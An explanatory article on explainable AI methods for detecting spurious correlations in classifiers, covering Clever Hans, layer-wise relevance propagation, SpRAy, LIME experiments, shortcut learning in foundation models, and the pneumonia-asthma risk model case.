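# Using explainable models to find spurious correlations and to learn from game-playing AI

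## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean to see a model's reasoning?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that develops methods for showing people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the examples are close to the right answers. A neural network, the kind of model that most of this research concerns, can have millions of these numbers in many layers, and reading them one by one doesn't show how the network reaches its outputs. Its developers can know how often it is right without knowing what it bases its outputs on.

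That gap matters in two situations. A model may be accurate for a bad reason, and its users want to find that out before they rely on it. Or it may be better than any human, as the strongest chess and Go programs are, and people want to know what it has learned that they have missed. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) gave both as reasons for wanting explanations, calling them verifying a system and learning from it. Their other two reasons were improving the system and complying with the law.

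### The horse Clever Hans

The standard example of right answers for a bad reason is a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and appeared to add, divide, read, spell, name musical tones and know the calendar. Thousands of spectators, including professional animal trainers, watched for a signal and found none. Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that it had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had only asked whether the questioners were helping him on purpose.

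Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that settled the matter, in October and November of that year. His main method, described in *Clever Hans* (1911), was to ask the same kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, the horse was right in 98% of 42 tests where the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests where the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the total, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

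So the horse depended on something that the questioner supplied. Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders to find out whether it was something visible. With large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests in which it certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which it could. An earlier series of 108 tests with smaller blinders was hard to interpret because the horse kept straining to look around them. In 39 of those tests, Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner, and 72% of the answers in these doubtful tests were right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual sign.

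Pfungst found the sign by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner would lean forward very slightly to see the hoof better, and the horse began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and the horse stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements deliberately. Lowering his head a little started the tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for the sum of three and four but stayed bent forward until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen, and 26 tests of this kind gave similar results. The deliberate movements are the strongest evidence because they showed what Hans was responding to, and that it controlled his answer even when the answer was wrong, while the blinders showed only that he needed to see something.

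### Features, and how they go wrong

A feature is a property of the input, or a pattern computed from it, that a model uses to reach its output. For Hans, the feature was the movement of a head. For a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes, it may be a patch of colour or an outline. In one photograph that Samek and colleagues analysed, a network correctly classified the bird as a rooster based on its red comb and wattle, which few people would object to.

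A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but does not follow from the task, so it can fail elsewhere. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows well in such pictures but fail when the cow is on a beach; a classifier can also label an empty green hillside "herd of grazing sheep". *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) borrows a term from psychology, the Clever Hans effect, for correct answers that rest on a spurious correlation.

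Often the correlation comes from a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the answer, so that the two occur together although neither causes the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The hospital was the confounder because it determined the token and affected the odds of pneumonia. A network could therefore predict the disease fairly well from the token without learning much about lungs.

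An inadequate feature, by contrast, is relevant to the task but too crude or incomplete to decide it reliably. Surface texture is a good guide to what an animal is, but image networks of the late 2010s relied on it so heavily that they classified a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant. A developer can try to make a model ignore grass when identifying cows, because grass is not part of a cow. But fur is part of a cat, so a model that relies too heavily on texture needs to consider shape as well, rather than ignore texture and lose real evidence.

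### Why a high test score can miss the fault

Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. This guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on others, but not against spurious correlations, because a random split puts the same correlations into both parts.

To show this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and going by position. All three also work on test pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those pictures can't reveal which rule the network learned. When the experimenters placed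 the shapes elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, so it had gone by position. In this example, only an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish the rules.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 animal photographs, 500 of otters and 500 of beavers. Most of the otter pictures come from an agency that prints a watermark in the corner. The watermark appears on 450 of the otter pictures and 10 of the beaver pictures. The developer sets aside 200 photographs for testing in the same proportions, so 90 of the 100 otter pictures and 2 of the 100 beaver pictures have the watermark.

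A rule could use only the watermark, labeling a photograph "otter" if it has one and "beaver" if it doesn't. It would correctly label the 90 marked otters and the 98 unmarked beavers, which is 188 of the 200 photographs, or 94%. On 200 new photographs without watermarks, again half otters and half beavers, it would label every one "beaver", so its accuracy would fall to 50% and it would miss every otter. In general, if *p* is the share of otter pictures with a watermark, *q* is the share of beaver pictures with one, and the two classes are equally large, the rule's accuracy is (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2.

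A second rule might classify the animals by body shape and get 90% of them right, whatever is printed in the corner.

| Rule | Photographs from the same source | No watermarks | Watermark on every beaver, on no otter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark only | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| Body shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who looks only at the first column will choose the watermark rule and can justify the choice with its 94% score. Collecting more photographs from the same source does not help. Going from 200 test pictures to 20,000 shrinks the standard error of that score from about 1.7 percentage points to about 0.17, but the score still describes only marked photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for a model to learn such rules.

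The rule gets every unmarked otter wrong, so sorting the twelve errors in the test set by watermark would reveal it. But only someone who already suspected the watermark would think to sort them that way, or to run the test on photographs without the mark. In a real case, a classifier recognised horses by a source tag on the picture, and Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tag had gone unnoticed in a public dataset of almost 10,000 images. A good explanation can raise a suspicion that an out-of-distribution test can then confirm.

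### Why training favours such a rule

Ordinary training does not distinguish a watermark from an animal. The algorithm compares the model's outputs with the right answers and changes the model to reduce the error, using any feature that helps. Geirhos and colleagues call the resulting rules shortcuts if they work on test data of the same kind as the training data but fail under other conditions. They trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is the data, which must contain a feature that tends to appear with the right answer, as the agency's watermark does. The second is that a classifier learns only to separate the classes it is given, not what a typical otter looks like, so it can rely on a single distinguishing feature instead of the whole animal.

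The usual measure of error in classification adds to this by encouraging a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the otter example, the network soon gets most answers right by using the watermark. The size of each adjustment depends on the remaining error, so the adjustments become small and the network learns little about the animal's shape. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light signals food, it sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well.

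According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), when easier features are enough for correct classification, networks tend to learn them instead of the features that make up the object. This claim is circular if the only evidence that a feature is easy is that a network learned it. Geirhos and colleagues avoid the circularity, at least in part, by naming four things that together determine what is easy for a given model: its architecture, the training data, the measure of error, and the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers. Their stars and moons example shows how much architecture matters. The network that classified by position had connections from every pixel to every unit of the next layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut, though it might well have found another.

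The problem also occurs in language models. The same survey cites BERT, a model from 2018, which did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Based on such cases, the survey recommends never crediting a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result, a rule adapted from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals. This seems right as a default for interpreting good scores, but it isn't a method for finding the shortcut.

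### Kinds of explanation

There are two basic ways to see what a model relies on. One is to build an interpretable model, which people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms. The other is to apply a separate method to a trained model that people can't read, which produces a post hoc explanation.

Suppose the otter classifier were interpretable and consisted of one line:

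score = 2.9 × watermark + 0.4 × slim tail − 1.0

Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model answers "otter" when the score is above zero. A watermark alone gives a score of 1.9 and a slim tail alone gives −0.6, so the tail never changes the answer. A reader can see the whole fault in the formula, and because the formula is the model, its description of the model must be correct. But the formula does not show why otters and watermarks went together in the data. Explaining that requires knowing about the agency.

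Samek and Müller (2019) observe in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that scientists long preferred linear models like this one for that reason, even though neural networks often predict better. Explaining a network requires a post hoc method. LIME, a well-known example, creates many variations of a single input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple, readable function to the results. Near that input, the function behaves roughly as the network does, but it is a separate model and can misrepresent the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no method available to them could do so. The methods give a reduced form of that explanation, usually a set of scores.

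Explanations also differ in scope, since they may account for one decision or for the behaviour of the whole model. In a linear model the two are nearly the same, because each feature has the same weight in every case. In a network they can differ, as Lapuschkin and colleagues show with one that recognises ships. The wheelhouse mattered most in one photograph, and the sails or the bow in others. An average over all the photographs only highlighted the centre of the image, where ships tend to be, without identifying any feature of a ship.

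Explanations of single decisions have the opposite weakness, because one example may not show how the model behaves on others. For an otter photograph without a watermark, the formula above gives contributions of 0 from the watermark and 0.4 from the tail. Anyone who studied only that picture would conclude that the model relies on tails. A picture with the watermark would reveal the fault at once. Samek and Müller rightly stress that one test image can be enough to expose a bad rule, but only if the rule affects the model's decision on that image. They therefore treat explanations of a model's overall behaviour as a separate type, produced for instance by grouping many single explanations into a few distinct strategies. They also distinguish explanations of what the model's internal units have come to represent, and explanations by example, which point to the training examples that best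 represent what the model has learned.

Most explanations of single decisions are attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the picture. Samek and colleagues compare two kinds of attribution, and a person reading a heatmap needs to know which kind it shows. Sensitivity analysis scores pixel *i* by the size of the derivative |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the output *f*. The other kind splits the output into shares *R*ᵢ, one for each pixel, that add up to *f*. In the rooster photograph, some yellow flowers hid part of the bird. Sensitivity analysis highlighted the flowers, since changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster, while the shares went to the comb and wattle. Neither result is a mistake, because the two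 methods measure different things. In the otter formula, the watermark has a share of zero in an unmarked picture, but the sensitivity to it is still 2.9, because adding a mark would reverse the answer.

A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which feature of that part the network used. If it highlights a watermark, the viewer can easily identify the feature. If it highlights a cat's flank, the network may have used the texture of the fur, its colour or the curve of the body, and the heatmap does not distinguish between these. Inadequate features are therefore harder to catch with a heatmap than misplaced ones. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of active pixels does not establish.

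For this reason, some methods look for concepts, which are properties that people have words for, such as "striped" or, in chess, "the king is exposed". These methods work on the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a named concept from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. The further an input's activations lie in that direction, the more of the concept the input has. Concepts are easier than pixels to discuss with an expert, but somebody usually has to choose them in advance, so a researcher who never thought of watermarks won't build a probe for them.

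### Checking a model and learning from it

All of these methods serve both of the purposes that Samek and colleagues named. To check a model, an expert compares what it relies on with what it ought to rely on. Their example is a model of pneumonia risk that rated asthma patients as safer than others, which any doctor would have recognised as a danger. An expert can also learn from a model, because it has been trained on far more examples than any person could study and its features may contain something the expert doesn't know. They mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that a Go expert called "not a human move" and that later decided the game. Samek and Müller add that in the sciences the pattern behind a prediction is often more valuable than the prediction, for example when it links a gene to a disease.

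Researchers in the field have doubts about whether explanations achieve either purpose. Orgad and colleagues want to judge this research by the decisions that people would not have made without it. They report that for 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme, at least one reviewer found too little that anyone could act on. Withdrawing a faulty classifier would meet their standard, and so would teaching a chess player an idea that came from a machine. They count the chess example among the cases that researchers have tested properly.

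Both uses start when a model relies on something that an expert would not have used. Agreement is reassuring, but it reveals no error and teaches nothing new. When they disagree, the unfamiliar feature may be a spurious correlation or machine-unique knowledge, which is knowledge that a model uses and that people do not yet have. A heatmap looks the same in either case. Experts cannot tell the two apart by their own surprise either, because, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, which solution counts as intended is in the eye of the beholder, and in medicine the aim may be to do better than the human rule instead of copying it. Their definition of a shortcut also requires the rule to fail when conditions change, which depends less on anyone's intentions. An odd rule that keeps working in new hospitals, or against new opponents, is not a shortcut in that sense.

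Hans, the horse Pfungst studied, was an example of both. Pfungst's investigation showed that Hans could not do arithmetic, but that he could reliably detect a jerk of the head from as far as three and a half metres away. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf admits that he had not expected the signals to be movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a sharp-eyed circus manager had missed. The investigation also changed what psychologists thought about the eyesight of horses and about how much people reveal without knowing it.

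## How do heatmaps and clustering reveal that a classifier uses the wrong feature?

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to expose the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. LRP is one of the methods that divide a model's output among the pixels. How it calculates each pixel's share determines what an LRP heatmap can prove.

### From the output back to the pixels

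A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually replacing a negative sum with zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows the same connections backward. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units below it in the same way, until it reaches the pixels.

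Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to unit *j* in the next layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ its contribution to *j*. The basic rule is:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *k* runs over all the units that feed into *j*. For each unit *j*, the fractions in brackets add up to 1, so all of its relevance goes to the layer below. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the pixel relevances add up to the output score.

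Suppose a small network for detecting otters has two inputs (watermark and slim tail), two middle units, A and B, and one output unit. A photograph has both features, so both inputs are 1. A receives 3 from the watermark and 1 from the tail, which gives it an activation of 4. B receives 1 from each, which gives it 2. The output unit multiplies A by 1 and B by 0.5, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5.

On the way back, A gets a relevance of 4 and B gets 1. The watermark supplied three quarters of A's input and half of B's, and the tail supplied the rest:

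*R*(watermark) = ¾ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 3.5

*R*(slim tail) = ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

The two shares add up to 5, and a heatmap would show 70% of the relevance on the watermark.

Real networks also have negative weights, which can make the basic rule unstable. If one input contributes 3 to a unit and another contributes −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the rule turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. Variants of LRP add a small number to the denominator, or treat positive and negative contributions separately. These variants produce somewhat different heatmaps.

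Many other divisions of a score of 5 also add up to 5, so conservation alone does not show that a division is right. In the small network, deleting the watermark lowers the score by exactly 3.5, because both middle units stay active. In a large network, deleting part of an image switches some units off and others on, so the score may fall by more or less than that part's share.

### The copyright tag

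PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on twenty classes, such as cars, boats and horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

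The Fisher vector model and the network did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with horses above those without. Over all twenty classes, the network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector model 60.0%. Horses were thus one of the older model's best classes, and its score gave no reason to look more closely.

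The network's heatmaps placed the relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's placed most of it on a small line of text naming the source, in the lower left corner of certain pictures. When the researchers checked the photographs, they found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same online archive of horse photography.

The researchers then edited pictures to test the suspicion. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse. Like Pfungst's deliberate head movements, pasting the tag produced the wrong answer on demand. The edits covered only a few pictures, but a comparison across the test set showed the same pattern. The Fisher vector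 model found a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without, while the tag made little difference to the network.

The tag can't account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, and in these the model relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it counted boats that hid the water as evidence against the class. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on dry land as "aeroplane".

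Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the network did better. The Fisher vector model computes separate summaries for different areas of the picture, so it can easily learn to rely on something in one corner. The network had also been trained on many more animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had features for recognising horses before it was given the PASCAL photographs. Neither reason implies that deep networks are safe in general, and the same network also had a fault.

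### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Finding the tag this way required someone to look at individual heatmaps, which is slow and can miss a rare strategy. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same work, sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups so that a person can inspect a few examples from each group.

The procedure first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks each one to the same size, 20 by 20 cells in the experiments. It then links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. A table *W* records the links, with *W*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. A second table, *D*, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The procedure then finds groups of heatmaps using the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*, which describe how the links connect the heatmaps.

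If each heatmap *i* has a value *v*ᵢ, multiplying these values by *L* gives, for each heatmap, the sum of the differences *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ over the heatmaps *j* linked to it. When a group has no links to the rest, giving its members the value 1 and all other heatmaps the value 0 makes every sum zero, so each separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero. Groups in real data usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero. The number of eigenvalues before a jump to larger values, called an eigengap, indicates how many groups there are.

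For the Fisher vector model's heatmaps of horse pictures, the eigenvalues indicated four groups. The heatmaps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and similar objects. In the other two groups, the heatmaps highlighted the tag, one group for portrait pictures and the other for landscape pictures. The network's heatmaps did not separate this way, and neither did the photographs themselves, which the same procedure grouped by the colours and layout of the scene.

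The tag formed two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, and the tag is in a different place in tall pictures than in wide ones. This also shows a limit of the method, since a cue that appears in a new place each time might not form a group at all.

SpRAy also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all twenty classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had padded each rectangular photograph by repeating its border pixels. For photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain blue strips. In one small group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was on those strips, mostly at the top and bottom.

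To check this, the team made the pictures square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs, with strips of random noise lowering it most and strips of plain sky blue much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this was a weaker fault than the horse tag. But the developers introduced it when they prepared the pictures, so no one could have found it by checking the original photographs.

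Lapuschkin and colleagues tried two simpler approaches, comparing how often two models succeeded on each class and on pictures with and without some feature. The models' scores differed most on birds, dogs and sheep, so comparing classes did not single out horses. Splitting the horse pictures by whether they contained a hurdle suggested that the network relied on hurdles too, because it did better on pictures with them. But its heatmaps showed relevance on the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and none on the hurdle. Hurdles occurred together with a view of the horse that the network classified easily.

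SpRAy cannot determine whether a strategy is legitimate. The group with riders and the group with tags are equally valid results of the calculation, so a person has to decide whether a rider is acceptable evidence for a horse.

### Explaining a model from its outputs alone

LRP needs access to a model's internal weights and a suitable rule for each type of layer. LIME, which fits a simple function to a model's outputs for many variations of one input, needs only those outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. For an image, each variation *z* is a copy with random patches of similar pixels greyed out. The simple function is a linear formula *g* that predicts the model's output *f*(*z*) from a list *z*′ of which patches remain. LIME chooses the formula that minimises:

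Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so the formula has to be most accurate there. The formula is limited to a set number of patches, ten in one image example, and the patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation. For text, the method deletes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people detect a bad model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without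 snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanation for each picture.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

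The explanations clearly helped the students name the feature, but their effect on trust is less certain. Seventeen students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and both of its errors suggested that it relied on snow. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. The experimenters had also planted an extreme fault in a part of the picture that everyone can name, which is easier to find than a flaw that nobody has reason to suspect.

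Their experiment with text used a fault already in the data. In a well-known collection of posts from online discussion groups, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second version after removing many such words from the training data. It scored only 88.6% on the original test, but 69.0% on web pages about the two subjects, where the first version scored 57.3%.

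Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online to compare explanations from the two versions. The participants had basic knowledge of religion but no training in machine learning. They saw up to six words for each of six documents, and were good at choosing the version that worked better on the web pages. They did better when an algorithm chose the documents to cover as many important words as possible than when it chose at random. This experiment is more convincing evidence than the husky one, although choosing the better of two models is easier than noticing a fault in a single model.

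How the user divides the input into pieces also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tone covers the whole picture, so greying out individual patches can't explain the label.

### Models trained without labels

The classifiers described so far learned from images with class labels. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned from a huge collection of images without such labels, and train a small classifier on top of it. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar images should get similar numbers. If the representation depends on the wrong feature, every classifier built on it can have the same fault.

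LRP explains a class score, which a representation doesn't have. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explained why a model treats two images as similar. They computed a similarity score by multiplying the images' representations, which are lists of numbers, entry by entry and adding up the products. They then used BiLRP, a variant of LRP, to divide this score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For example, a strong link between the lower left corners of two pictures means that the model treats the pictures as similar because of what is in those corners.

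Researchers found that CLIP, a model that learned by matching images from the internet with their captions, represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. A medical version of CLIP linked chest X-rays through the text printed on them. To measure the logo's effect, the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on ordinary test pictures to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every picture. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost at most 0.3 percentage points.

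SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' representations of fish photographs depended instead on the people holding the fish. On a test with sixteen kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins when the test included only pictures with people in them. All these classifiers still got most pictures right, so the shortcuts accounted for only part of their accuracy.

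Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the faults more to the training procedures than to the data. CLIP has to match pictures with captions, and printed text often helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the centre is a reliable sign that they do. This explanation fits the pattern, but CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures, so comparing the finished models does not fully separate the effect of the training procedure from that of the data.

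Another of their cases shows that an ordinary heatmap can be falsely reassuring. A simple program for factory inspection flagged a product as defective if its picture differed too much from pictures of sound products. The heatmaps put most of the relevance on the actual defects, with some spread over the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by position, which separates broad shapes from fine differences between neighbouring pixels. Most of the relevance that the defects didn't explain came from the fine differences. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the program lost a signal it depended on and missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%.

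A person still has to choose which pairs of images to examine and recognise what links them. Whether the link is a fault depends on the task. Reading text helps a model find pictures of shop signs but is harmful when it classifies trucks, and the people who train a foundation model don't know which of these tasks its users will want it to do.

### Automating the search

Newer methods try to reduce how much people have to inspect by eye. One way is to compare the highlighted region with a box a person has drawn around the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into square patches and process each patch as a separate item, called a token. A common version uses 196 tokens. The method removes them one at a time and records how much the model's confidence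 in the right class falls.

LIME has to fill a missing patch with grey, and a network may react to the grey itself. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so nothing has to fill the gap. Two ratios then compare the tokens outside the box with those inside it. The first divides the average fall in confidence outside by the average fall inside, and the second uses the largest falls instead. A value above 1 means the tokens outside matter more.

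The two ratios can give different results. Suppose 100 tokens lie outside the box, and removing the one with a watermark lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.30, while removing any of the other 99 changes nothing. Removing one of the 96 tokens inside lowers the confidence by 0.01 on average and by 0.10 at most. The ratio of averages is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3, which looks harmless, but the ratio of the largest falls is 0.30/0.10 = 3, which reveals the watermark's influence.

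With these ratios, Kang and colleagues found ImageNet classes in which several different models relied on things outside the object, such as watermarks and backgrounds, in many pictures. Models with the same architecture also differed substantially depending on their training. But removing one token at a time can miss a cue that appears twice, since the model can use the remaining copy. The method also needs people to draw the boxes, and it treats everything inside a box as legitimate, so it would not flag a model for relying on the texture of a cat's fur or on a watermark printed across the cat.

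Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious correlations without boxes or a prior suspicion. They train a second network, in which only a few units are active at a time, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's internal computation. Such units tend to respond to a single recognisable thing, so the researchers treat each one as a concept. The weights between units indicate how strongly one concept promotes another, regardless of the image.

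For each class, the method finds the concept that most influences the model's answer, then the other concepts that feed into it. It counts how often each of these is active alongside the main concept in pictures of the class. The method treats a concept as spurious if it has a large weight but rarely occurs with the class. In a model trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti as spurious for freight cars and bird feeders as spurious for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had found both by other means.

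To check the weights, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average values. Over 50 classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not lower it. The weights therefore identify concepts that affect the model's predictions. The check doesn't show that the concepts flagged as spurious are the harmful ones, and we can't tell from two examples that agree with earlier findings how many flags would be false alarms.

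The rule also depends on the pictures used for counting. If 90% of the otter pictures have a watermark, the watermark has a large weight and occurs with otters very often, so the method would call it causal. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three collections to reduce this risk, but the collections may share a bias, for example if photographers everywhere tend to find cows on grass. A genuine sign of an animal could also look spurious if it is rarely visible in photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations and that a person has to interpret the concepts. For example, someone has to notice that the pictures that activate a unit all contain graffiti, and know that graffiti doesn't make something a freight car.

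## What have readable models and audits uncovered in medical AI?

Doctors can often judge whether a feature should affect a diagnosis, just as anyone can see that graffiti doesn't make something a freight car. This makes medicine a good field for testing whether people catch more faults when they can see what a model relies on. The best-known case involves patient records instead of images and a model simple enough to read directly.

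### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project at several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

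*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project decided not to use the networks on patients. Another of the project's methods produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The data did show this pattern, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average.

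Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If doctors send all of them to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, well below the roughly 11% for all the patients. A model trained on these records correctly predicts what happens to asthmatic patients under the usual care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that produced the low rate, and 200 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients would die instead of 50.

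Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this danger, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Testing at another hospital wouldn't help either if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and knew several ways to remove it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they were.

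### Reading a sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, and the left side is its log odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a risk score. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and people can view it as a coloured grid. The model adds the scores, so a reader can look at each term separately. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced the pairs because models with only single-feature curves were significantly less accurate than more complex models. The pneumonia model uses ten of the 1,035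 possible pairs.

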